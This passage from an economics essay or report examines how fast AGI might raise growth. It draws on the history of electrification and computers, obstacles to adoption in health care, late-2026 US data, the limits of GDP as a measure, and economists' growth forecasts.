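In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how all the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and how one broken shaft could stop an entire room.

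American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. The early motors replaced the steam engine but turned the same shafts, and in some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came only when every machine had its own motor. Builders could then leave out the shafts and the heavy walls that supported them, put the whole factory on one floor, and arrange the machines in the order materials moved. Workers could also change one department without shutting down the others.

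Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. By Devine's figures, American factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with about 5% fewer hours of work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

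Most of the delay was sensible. An owner whose steam-driven factory still worked would have lost money by knocking it down, and electricity from the utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright add that rising labour costs, which had little to do with electricity, also encouraged adoption. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier, so firms had a strong reason to save labour. This forty-year delay therefore depended on the price of power, the age of the buildings and the cost of workers, and a major technology that arrived under better conditions could spread faster.

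Productivity gains were also smaller outside the factories. Total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year. With the investment that usually follows, such a rise would support about 3% annual growth in output per worker. Even at its best, then, electrification sped up growth only mildly.

### Computers and the work nobody counted

The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that people could have made the same complaint about electricity in 1900, when power stations were about as old as microprocessors were in 1990. As David expected, productivity growth later improved. Annual growth in output per hour in American businesses rose from 1.5% in the first half of the 1990s to about 2.5% from 1995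 to 1998, though the faster growth didn't last.

David also saw a reason computers might take longer than motors. An unsigned summary of his paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, explains that factory buildings eventually wear out and owners have to replace them, but a firm's records and procedures don't, so a company can go on using a bad approval process for fifty years. This applies at least as much to AI, since a firm would have to change those procedures.

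Official statistics mostly miss what firms spend on changing how they work. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $20 million of goods a year. The firm has ten of them spend a year redesigning how it works, so output falls to $18 million. The year after, all 100 are back at their jobs and produce $24 million. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 33%, although the real improvement was 20%. The ten workers' redesign was valuable, but statisticians didn't count it as output.

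Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this dip followed by an exaggerated rise a J-curve in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When they counted this kind of hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, their estimate of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. If that gap had built up over thirty years, the official figures would have understated growth by about half a percentage point a year. This makes Karpathy's failure to find computers in the GDP figures a little less telling.

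The same thing could happen after AGI. If thousands of firms spent 2036 and 2037 reorganising, growth would look slower than it was in those years and faster than it was around 2040. But errors of this size couldn't hide growth of 30% a year.

### What a hospital would have to settle

Health care makes up about 18% of the American economy and faces nearly every obstacle to adoption found in other industries. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), AI already reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, yet adoption has been very slow.

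A hospital group that wanted an AGI to read scans without a radiologist would need to know how often the AGI missed something with the group's own scanners and patients. One serious miss per 1,000 scans may be better than the group's radiologists manage, but it would still mean a thousand serious misses a year for a group that reads a million scans. Measuring the miss rate would take time, because some missed cancers don't show up for a year or more.

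The group would also need approval under medical device rules. Regulators approve a device for stated uses, which suits a program that looks for one disease better than an AGI that could give an opinion on anything and might keep learning after the regulator had tested it. The European Union's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk, which will bring extensive paperwork.

American law doesn't settle who pays when an algorithm misses a tumour. The hospital's simplest protection is to have a doctor check and sign every reading, but this takes up much of the time the AGI was supposed to save. Insurers make the problem worse by paying only for listed services. If the list includes a doctor's reading but not a machine's, the hospital earns nothing from the machine's work. Each state also has its own licensing boards, and doctors have an interest in how those boards define medical practice.

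Professions and unions can also resist openly. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024 and won a contract that bars fully automated terminals until 2030. Managers may also be reluctant to replace workers. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the podcast Justified Posteriors that when an organisation has plenty of money to share, nobody wants to be the manager who fires people.

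Even if everyone wanted to automate a hospital, its staff would have to tell the AGI things that nobody has written down, such as which surgeon expects a phone call before a transfer and which dates in the old records system are wrong. Such knowledge seems to have protected workers so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely on written knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in jobs that people learn through practice.

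Hospitals adopt AI quickly when these obstacles don't apply. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that about 7,000 of its doctors had used software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. They used it in roughly 2.5 million visits in a little over a year. But the software saved about 15,700 hours of note-writing, or less than half a minute per visit. Doctors still had to see and diagnose patients and check the notes.

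By a rough calculation, if AGI eventually allowed American health care to produce 30% more with the same staff and equipment, GDP would be about 5% higher. That would add half a percentage point a year to growth if the change took ten years, but less than 0.2 points if it took thirty. Slow adoption in health care could therefore hold growth down, but it couldn't prevent a boom in other industries, at least until health care made up a much larger share of spending.

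### Whether AGI could do its own installation

Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors because the motors couldn't adapt to existing layouts. An AGI could join a firm in much the same way as a new employee, whom firms already know how to set up with an account, introduce to colleagues and correct when she makes early mistakes. It could read the company's files in a day, ask the staff about whatever the files left out, write the software that connected it to the company's systems, and prepare the evidence for a regulator. AI Frontiers points out that electricity and steam could never speed up their own adoption in this way.

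This argument deals well with reorganisation costs and unrecorded knowledge, which together explain much of the delay in adopting electricity and computers. It does little to address liability and licensing, which don't depend on how capable the AGI is.

Bryan divides adoption into four stages. First, individuals use a technology to do their existing tasks faster, as students and programmers have done with AI. Second, organisations use it for their existing tasks, which is harder because people have to agree to it. Third, organisations take on new tasks that the technology has made worthwhile. Fourth, they make changes that also require outsiders, such as suppliers, customers or regulators, to act. Shipping containers, for example, saved little until ports, ships, railways and lorries could all handle them. Bryan said in 2026 that he hadn't come across any large established organisation that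 had reached the third stage for anything important.

AGI would probably get firms through the second and third stages much faster, since the obstacles there are largely planning, writing software and training people. The fourth stage would still depend on outsiders, who might also have AGIs to help them but would have their own reasons to refuse.

New firms could avoid some of this, because a company that started with AGI would have no old procedures to replace and no staff to lay off. The podcast's hosts, Benzell and Fradkin, put versions of this argument to Bryan, who partly agreed. He thinks that if the video-rental chain Blockbuster had bought Netflix, managers who understood shops would have stopped Netflix from moving to streaming, and another company would have beaten Blockbuster later. But he doubts that a new university could displace Harvard quickly, and he says nobody can out-compete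 a government. Fradkin's counterexample was Uber, which entered cities where it was banned and became so popular that politicians gave in.

New firms run by AI could stay small for years and then quickly take much of a market. If they started with 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have about 3% after five years and half after nine. Software firms might grow that fast, because they need little besides computing power and customers, but a new bank or airline would first need licences, capital and a reputation. If AGI arrived in 2035, competition from new firms could therefore hardly affect GDP before 2040 but matter a great deal by the mid-2040s. Established firms that expected this competition would probably start to reorganise sooner.

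Benzell also mentioned Trammell's argument that if most countries hold back, one that doesn't will eventually overtake them all. But the others wouldn't feel the pressure for a while. A country growing by 10% a year needs about nine years to double in size relative to one growing by 2%. Governments might change course much sooner out of fear of military weakness.

Evidence from the AI agents of 2026 gives some support to both sides. AI's translation of the program Bun shows how quickly an organisation can hand over a large job when it owns the code and has tests to check the result. But Anthropic's staff, who have strong reasons to reorganise around AI, reported personal gains far larger than the speed-up in the company's progress. If so much of the individual gain is lost at a firm this well placed to use AI, other firms will probably lose more. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR,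 in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model*, that he expects the technology to keep developing very fast but to reach the economy more slowly than people think. His forecast is somewhat more credible because his company would benefit if investors believed the opposite.

### Who uses AI, and what they gain from it

Surveys of businesses show much lower AI adoption than surveys of workers. The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and, for most of the survey's history, asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that the share that had was below 10% in most sectors. When the Bureau widened the question in late 2025 to include any business function, the national share was about 18%. In surveys of American workers, nearly half report using AI.

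*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov and colleagues, reports a figure of about 70% from a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. These figures can all be right, because the Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing business and a bank as one firm each, and an employee can use a chatbot that her employer hasn't adopted. More than 80% of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year.

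Controlled studies measure the gains better. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues studied about 7,000 office workers at 66 firms and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI tool built into their email and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of other work they did. Bryan's first two stages would predict this result, because a worker can write emails faster on her own but can't cancel meetings or reassign duties without her colleagues.

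Gains are larger when an employer builds the tool into a narrow job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The record is mixed for harder work. In an early 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

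The Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. Workers said that AI chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but neither earnings nor working hours had changed noticeably by 2024.

Bryan expects that in five years nobody will read studies like these of 2025's AI, and he is right that they show very little about AGI. The programmers' trial is already out of date, because coding agents are now much better. The studies of whole firms should stay relevant for longer, because they found that time savings did not lead to more output, and the cause was organisation more than technology.

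### The American economy in late 2026

American GDP grew about 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be 4.3% if that pace lasted a whole year. That annual rate was the fastest in three years, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. The first estimate was only 3.4%, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the revision came largely from new figures for software prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more real output. A quarter's measured growth rate can therefore change by nearly a percentage point even though nobody produced anything more.

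Official statistics have no category for AI investment, but spending on information-processing equipment and software is a rough guide. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, investment in the equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. If the equipment was about 3% of GDP and software about 2%, together they contributed roughly 1.3 percentage points to annualized GDP growth, before subtracting imports.

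That allowance is large, because the United States imports many of its chips and servers. When an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 million and so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so GDP doesn't change. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) puts the subtraction for all imports at 2.58 points. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler, writing for the newspaper Kommersant, attribute about 1.5 points to imports of AI equipment, partly because companies were stocking up before new tariffs in December. These imports only cancel out investment already counted in GDP, so Kommersant was wrong to conclude that AI investment was holding growth back. But on these rough numbers, purchases of equipment and software made almost no direct contribution to the 4.3% growth.

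AI also affected growth by raising share prices, since richer households spent some of the gains, and by competing with other industries for workers and parts. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13% annual rate.

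Investment isn't a gain in productivity, even when a country makes all the equipment itself. If a data centre costs $1 billion to build, GDP includes that $1 billion whether the building later runs useful software or stands empty. The investment boom of 2026 is good evidence that investors expect the software to be useful, but it can't show whether they are right.

Output per hour is a better guide, and its growth looks fairly ordinary. It grew at a 3.6% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 but was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A later upward revision to GDP would add perhaps a quarter of a point to the yearly figure. Part of the increase comes from workers having more equipment. If capital per hour of work grew by 3% over the year, for example, it would account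 for about one of the 2.1 points.

US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The improvement began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, which is a reason not to credit AI with the difference. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth slowed a little while the use of AI increased.

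These numbers are evidence against the view that the AI of 2026 has already transformed the economy, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI. A year like this one is consistent both with growth staying near 2% for good and with growth taking off once machines can do nearly all intellectual work.

Workers' share of income might give an earlier sign. In the third quarter, workers received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, about half as much as output per hour. If machines began to replace workers on a large scale, the share would fall, probably much faster than it has so far. But the share has been declining since about 2000, and rising profits at a few large companies can lower it without any automation.

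The clearest effect AI may have had so far is on young people's jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed jobs rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. That gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

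Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed rising interest rates when the first version appeared in 2025. That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. But the gap is smaller in national surveys and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some differences existed before ChatGPT. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains part of it, though nobody can yet say how much.

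Whatever the cause, the effect on the whole economy is small. Young workers in exposed jobs are perhaps 3% of the workforce, so a 19% shortfall among them amounts to about 0.6% of all jobs. In the same payroll records, total employment rose by 6%, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by 4%.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Adopting AI this way is easy, since nobody has to lose a job or agree to a new one, but it is slow. If a firm stopped hiring for the work an AGI could do, and a tenth of the people doing that work left each year, half of them would be gone after between six and seven years, or by about 2042 if AGI arrived in 2035. The firm would move faster only if it laid people off, which a cheaper rival might force it to do.

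## What people would buy, and what GDP would miss

Even if firms adopted AGI quickly and produced far more with it, measured growth could stay moderate. Real GDP growth is the average growth in output across all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. A product that has become nearly free often has little weight, so further increases in its output barely affect the average. The columnist Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that if farms doubled their productivity again tomorrow, GDP would hardly change.

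### When output rises a thousandfold

Suppose people spend 10% of their money on digital services, and AGI doubles the output of these services every year while the output of everything else grows by 1%. People have less and less use for the extra services, so each doubling cuts the services' price by about three-quarters and their share of spending by about half.

| Year | Digital services (start = 1) | Share of spending at year's end | Growth of real GDP |
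|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

After ten years people have about a thousand times as many digital services, but real GDP is only 25% higher, an average increase of 2.3% a year. Measured at the first year's prices, output would be 103 times as large, and at the final year's prices only about 10% larger. American statisticians average the results from old and new prices and link the periods together, and the table does the same from year to year.

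The result depends heavily on how much people spend on the fast-growing sector. If digital services started with a third of spending, growth would be 23% in the first year and average 5.7% a year over the whole period. If their share instead stayed at 10% because people kept finding new uses for them, growth would be about 8.6% every year.

AI's share of spending has risen so far. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, even though the price of using AI of a given ability fell by about 94% a year. Adjusted for quality, AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. If households had bought all of that output, and statisticians had accepted this estimate in full, it would have added perhaps 1.5 to 2 percentage points to growth in 2025.

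But firms use most AI to make other things, so it counts in GDP mainly through what they sell, just as a baker's flour counts through the price of the bread. The 2,000% figure is also based largely on test scores. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) argues that beyond some point, users may benefit less and less from extra speed and power.

New products can further widen the gap between GDP growth and technological progress. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, imagines an economy that automates everything it makes and also invents a new product. The economy grows by 30% a year for 14 years as nearly all spending moves to the new product, which then stops improving. Output of the old product now doubles every year, but the product accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year. Without the new product,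 GDP would have grown by 100% a year, but people would have been worse off.

This example supports forecasts of mild growth less than it seems to, because GDP rises 67-fold before its growth slows. Trammell thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push growth above 10% eventually, and he doesn't consider the argument a very strong reason to expect slow growth.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, notes that digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are free and effectively unlimited, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If every product in turn became almost free and spending moved to newer, scarce ones, GDP might never grow fast. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, likewise explains steady GDP growth by a constant flow of new goods, without an exponential rise in quantity, quality or variety. If either is right,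 150 years of 2% growth is much better evidence about future GDP figures than about how fast technology will change.

### Free services, light and longer lives

Price weighting would have these effects even if statisticians measured everything perfectly, but they also miss some things, such as free services. If AGI prepares a family's tax return for free, the accountant's fee disappears from GDP, and nothing replaces it until the family spends the money on something else.

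Brynjolfsson (2025) and his co-authors try to fill this gap with a measure called GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) describes how they offered people between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month and carried out the choice of one participant in 200. Counting Facebook's benefits this way would have added roughly 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. Ten equally valuable services would add about one point at most. Leaving that out of GDP could hide a mild acceleration, but not growth of 10%.

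Quality is harder to measure. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of light itself rather than the price of the things people buy to produce it. He found that ordinary price indexes had overstated the growth in its price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century, an error of nearly 4% a year. With lighting at 1% of spending, that error would lower measured annual growth by only 0.04 percentage points. But if all prices had errors half as large, true growth would have been about twice the official rate. Light is probably an extreme case, since few products have improved as much.

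GDP also leaves out most of the value of living longer. During the twentieth century, American life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77, while average income rose about sevenfold. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) recalls that Nordhaus asked friends whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the income of 1900, or the reverse. Nordhaus concluded that the gains in health and income were about equally valuable. If AGI led to a cheap pill that prevented most heart disease, GDP might even dip at first, because hospitals would perform fewer operations.

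Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose measuring progress by how much people will pay to stay alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, they value a "statistical life" at $10 million. This value rises when life gets better for any reason, including free services and cleaner air. It also rises when people are so rich that an extra dollar means little to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two, because people who can earn a high return postpone spending until an extra dollar is worth less to them. Their formula is:

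growth of lifetime wellbeing = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. In their March 2026 slides, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime wellbeing grew by 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year, from 1940 to 2024, which made it about seven times as high. A conventional calculation from consumption gives only about a doubling.

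The idea is attractive because it doesn't require listing everything GDP misses, but the results are very unstable. With an interest rate four percentage points above the return on short-term government debt, wellbeing would have fallen by more than half since 1940. In the slides, wellbeing also grows by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and shrinks by 0.5% a year after 1980, even though Americans now live several years longer and have the internet. This measure couldn't yet show within a decade whether AGI had transformed daily life.

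### Work that people want from people

Starbucks could have automated most of its coffee-making years ago. It tried running its shops with fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and started hiring more baristas. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects much of a rich economy to follow the same pattern. He argues that as machine-made goods get cheap, people will spend more on care, teaching, hospitality and performance, where they pay partly for the person. Machines could still do most of the tasks in such a job. Imas gave Patel the example of a doctor whose remaining task is to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient.

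According to research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that Imas cites, rising incomes explain more than 75% of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then services, while changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a print made by a person by 44%, but raised the value of one made by AI by only 21%.

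This is good evidence that richer people want more services, but weaker evidence that they will insist on human providers. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the sectors Imas has in mind, but most patients have never had the option of a machine that nurses as well as a person. Art is also a special case, because its buyers care more than most about who made what they are buying.

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, replies that people will keep inventing machine-made things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought new goods such as cars and smartphones, and wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of GDP.

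Trammell adds that human services take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers riding in a Waymo wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free, and a student can't spend an hour with a human tutor without giving up an hour with a machine that might teach better.

Trammell is writing about the long run, and new products take time to invent and spread. For the 2030s, Imas seems more likely to be right about nursing and young children's education, where people care a lot about whom they trust. Trammell's argument seems stronger for driving, tutoring and much of entertainment, where preferences could change within a few years of machines becoming clearly better.

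How far such a shift would slow growth depends partly on where people work. If machine-made output grew by 10% a year, and human services made up 30% of spending and didn't grow, GDP would grow by 7%. If human services rose to 60% of spending, GDP growth would fall to 4%. But workers replaced by machines could move into these jobs. If the number of people providing human services doubled over twenty years, those services would grow by about 3.5% a year, and GDP by about 6%.

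### Who would buy, and who would invest

Spending on human services would also return some of the owners' income to workers. Without that, or some other way of sharing income, the economy might produce more than anyone wanted to buy.

Imas illustrates the problem with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island produces only 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

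In his numerical version, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Even though prices fall by 30%, output drops by nearly half, because firms make only what they can sell.

That calculation leaves out investment, which is the standard answer to the problem. If owners save more, interest rates fall and firms borrow to build. A new power station adds to GDP just as a meal does, so output doesn't have to fall if owners choose to invest rather than consume more.

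When Imas adds investment to the model, the economy has to invest more than half its output to avoid shrinking, up from 15% before AGI. He calls this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Yet households in Korinek and Suh's model invest 56%. Whether such a high rate seems realistic therefore depends on whether owners expect new machines to be profitable. With AGI they would have good reason to expect this, at least while chips, robots and electricity were scarce.

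Investment would fall short if owners wanted nothing more, including products not yet invented, and firms expected no future customers. Interest rates might then have to go far below zero, which central banks can't easily set because people can hold cash. Imas thinks AGI probably wouldn't shrink the economy this way, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of forecasts. He suggests giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund, as Alaska does.

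He also describes a slower route to decline, from a model by Benzell and colleagues. In that model, automation lowers wages, so people save less and the capital stock shrinks. Today's owners gain, but later generations are poorer. This decline seems unlikely if the owners prefer building companies to spending their fortunes, as many of the richest people now do.

A temporary shortfall in spending is a more realistic danger for the 2030s. If firms laid off millions of office workers within two years, while new factories and power stations took five years to build, household spending could fall before investment made up for it. Governments could fill much of the gap with payments to households, as they did during the pandemic.

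### Mild growth in a transformed world

Measured GDP growth could be mild while technology and daily life changed enormously. This is quite plausible if AGI is confined to computers. Software, advice and entertainment could become almost free while people spent most of their money on housing, food and care, which would change more slowly. Mild growth is much less plausible once robots can do physical work too. Houses and vehicles would also become cheap, and new factories would count fully in GDP. Growth would stay mild only if people moved most of their spending to things that remained scarce and invested little in more machines.

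GDP growth could also overstate how fast daily life improves. If GDP grew by 10% a year for a decade while investment rose from 20% to 50% of output, consumption would grow by only about 5% a year.

Several people who expect mild growth are making a claim only about GDP. Karpathy predicts 2% growth in a world that will feel very foreign. Jones takes seriously the possibility that growth will stay at 2%, but believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Moll and Imas note that GDP may not fully capture the welfare gains from AI, so their 4% to 5% figure isn't an estimate of how much life will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader claim that work and institutions will also change slowly, so moderate GDP growth alone wouldn't prove them right.

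On the other side, Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast is about GDP, as are the Epoch AI simulations that show growth above 20%. If AGI came with capable robots and measured growth stayed at 4% for decades, both would be wrong, however impressive the technology was. But the century of technological progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could still happen in an economy growing at 4%.

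## What forecasters, models and markets expect

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to nearly thirty points. By 2035 the highest and lowest forecasts would differ by almost a quadrillion dollars, according to AI Frontiers. Much of the difference arises because forecasters assume AI with different capabilities, and most published forecasts aren't based on AGI.

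### One formula, two answers

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In the same year the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel arrived at 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much, using the same formula:

productivity gain = share of work AI can help with × share of that worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of all costs

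Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists Acemoglu's main inputs. AI can help with 20% of work, it will be worth using for 23% of that within ten years, and it cuts labour costs by 27% where firms use it. Labour is about 57% of the cost of the work, so this saving lowers the total cost by about 15%. Multiplying 20%, 23%, 27% and 57% gives 0.71%. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because the early studies of AI at work looked mostly at tasks that are easy to learn.

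Aghion and Bunel read the research on each input more optimistically. Slightly more than doubling each of the first three inputs is enough to produce the tenfold difference between the estimates. Acemoglu's 23% looks like the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study of which computer vision tasks were cheap enough to automate, and the price of using AI has fallen very quickly since. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI matched the computer boom in the United States, it would add 0.8 points a year, and if it matched electrification in Europe, it would add 1.3.

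Neither estimate describes a world with AGI. An AGI scenario would assume that AI could do closer to 60% of work, that all of this work would be worth automating, and that automating it would cost almost nothing. With those inputs, the formula gives a gain of about 34%, or roughly 3 percentage points a year over ten years. This isn't a proper forecast, because the formula is accurate only for small gains and leaves out extra investment and faster research. But it shows that Acemoglu's conclusion depends far more on his assumptions about AI than on his economics.

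The same applies to most of the fourteen forecasts that Cunningham collected. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI's contribution to growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. The bank Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points a year, excluding robots, for a decade once businesses have widely adopted AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assume that AI makes people 30% more productive at cognitive work, which is about 60% of the economy. That gives a one-time gain of 18%, and they add one point of growth a year from faster innovation.

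| Forecast | What AI does | Added growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Helps with a small share of tasks | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | Helps with a small but growing share | 0.15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Helps with a larger share | 0.7–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Replaces up to a quarter of current work, with no robots | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation | 2.8 |
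| Korinek and Suh | Does all work within 20 years | about 16 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | Does most tasks within 20 years | about 27 |

Cunningham lists the last two as 18 and 30 points, but those are total growth rates, so the table subtracts ordinary growth. Erdil, who led the work on GATE, has said he doesn't personally expect the American economy to average 30% growth over the next ten years.

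Forecasts from official institutions are mostly near the top of this table. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, describes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas whose central forecast is that AI will raise the trend growth of income per person to 2.1% for ten years. The paper also charts a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity and GDP falls to zero. None of the forecasts above Korinek and Suh's is about the effects of AGI, so they are all compatible with very fast growth after it.

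### A survey that assumes the machines arrive

The best test of the mild view is to ask people how fast the economy would grow if AI became extremely capable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026 that took about eight hours to complete. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or in policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public.

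In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Automated researchers finish in months or days what used to take years, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. This is AGI with capable robots, the most demanding of the three meanings of the term. The scenario describes what AI can do, and forecasters must judge for themselves how quickly anyone would use it.

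| Group | Expected GDP growth in 2045–49 | Expected growth if the rapid scenario happens | Typical range in that scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The typical forecaster gave growth a one-in-ten chance of falling below this range and a one-in-ten chance of rising above it. These are forecasts of total GDP, so growth per person would be a few tenths of a percentage point lower. On that basis, all the central forecasts are mild, with the AI experts' at the upper edge. The forecasts cover a period 15 to 19 years after machines overtake people at most work, so the economists expected mild growth even after allowing five or ten years for adoption.

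The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that social unrest or mass departures from the workforce would hold growth down in the rapid scenario.

This is strong evidence of what economists believe but weaker evidence of what would happen, partly because most of them were forecasting for a scenario they didn't expect. On average, they gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. The survey also showed them a chart of past growth while they answered, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards past growth rates. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and those economists were younger and less cited than those who didn't, although reweighting the answers by experience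 and region made little difference.

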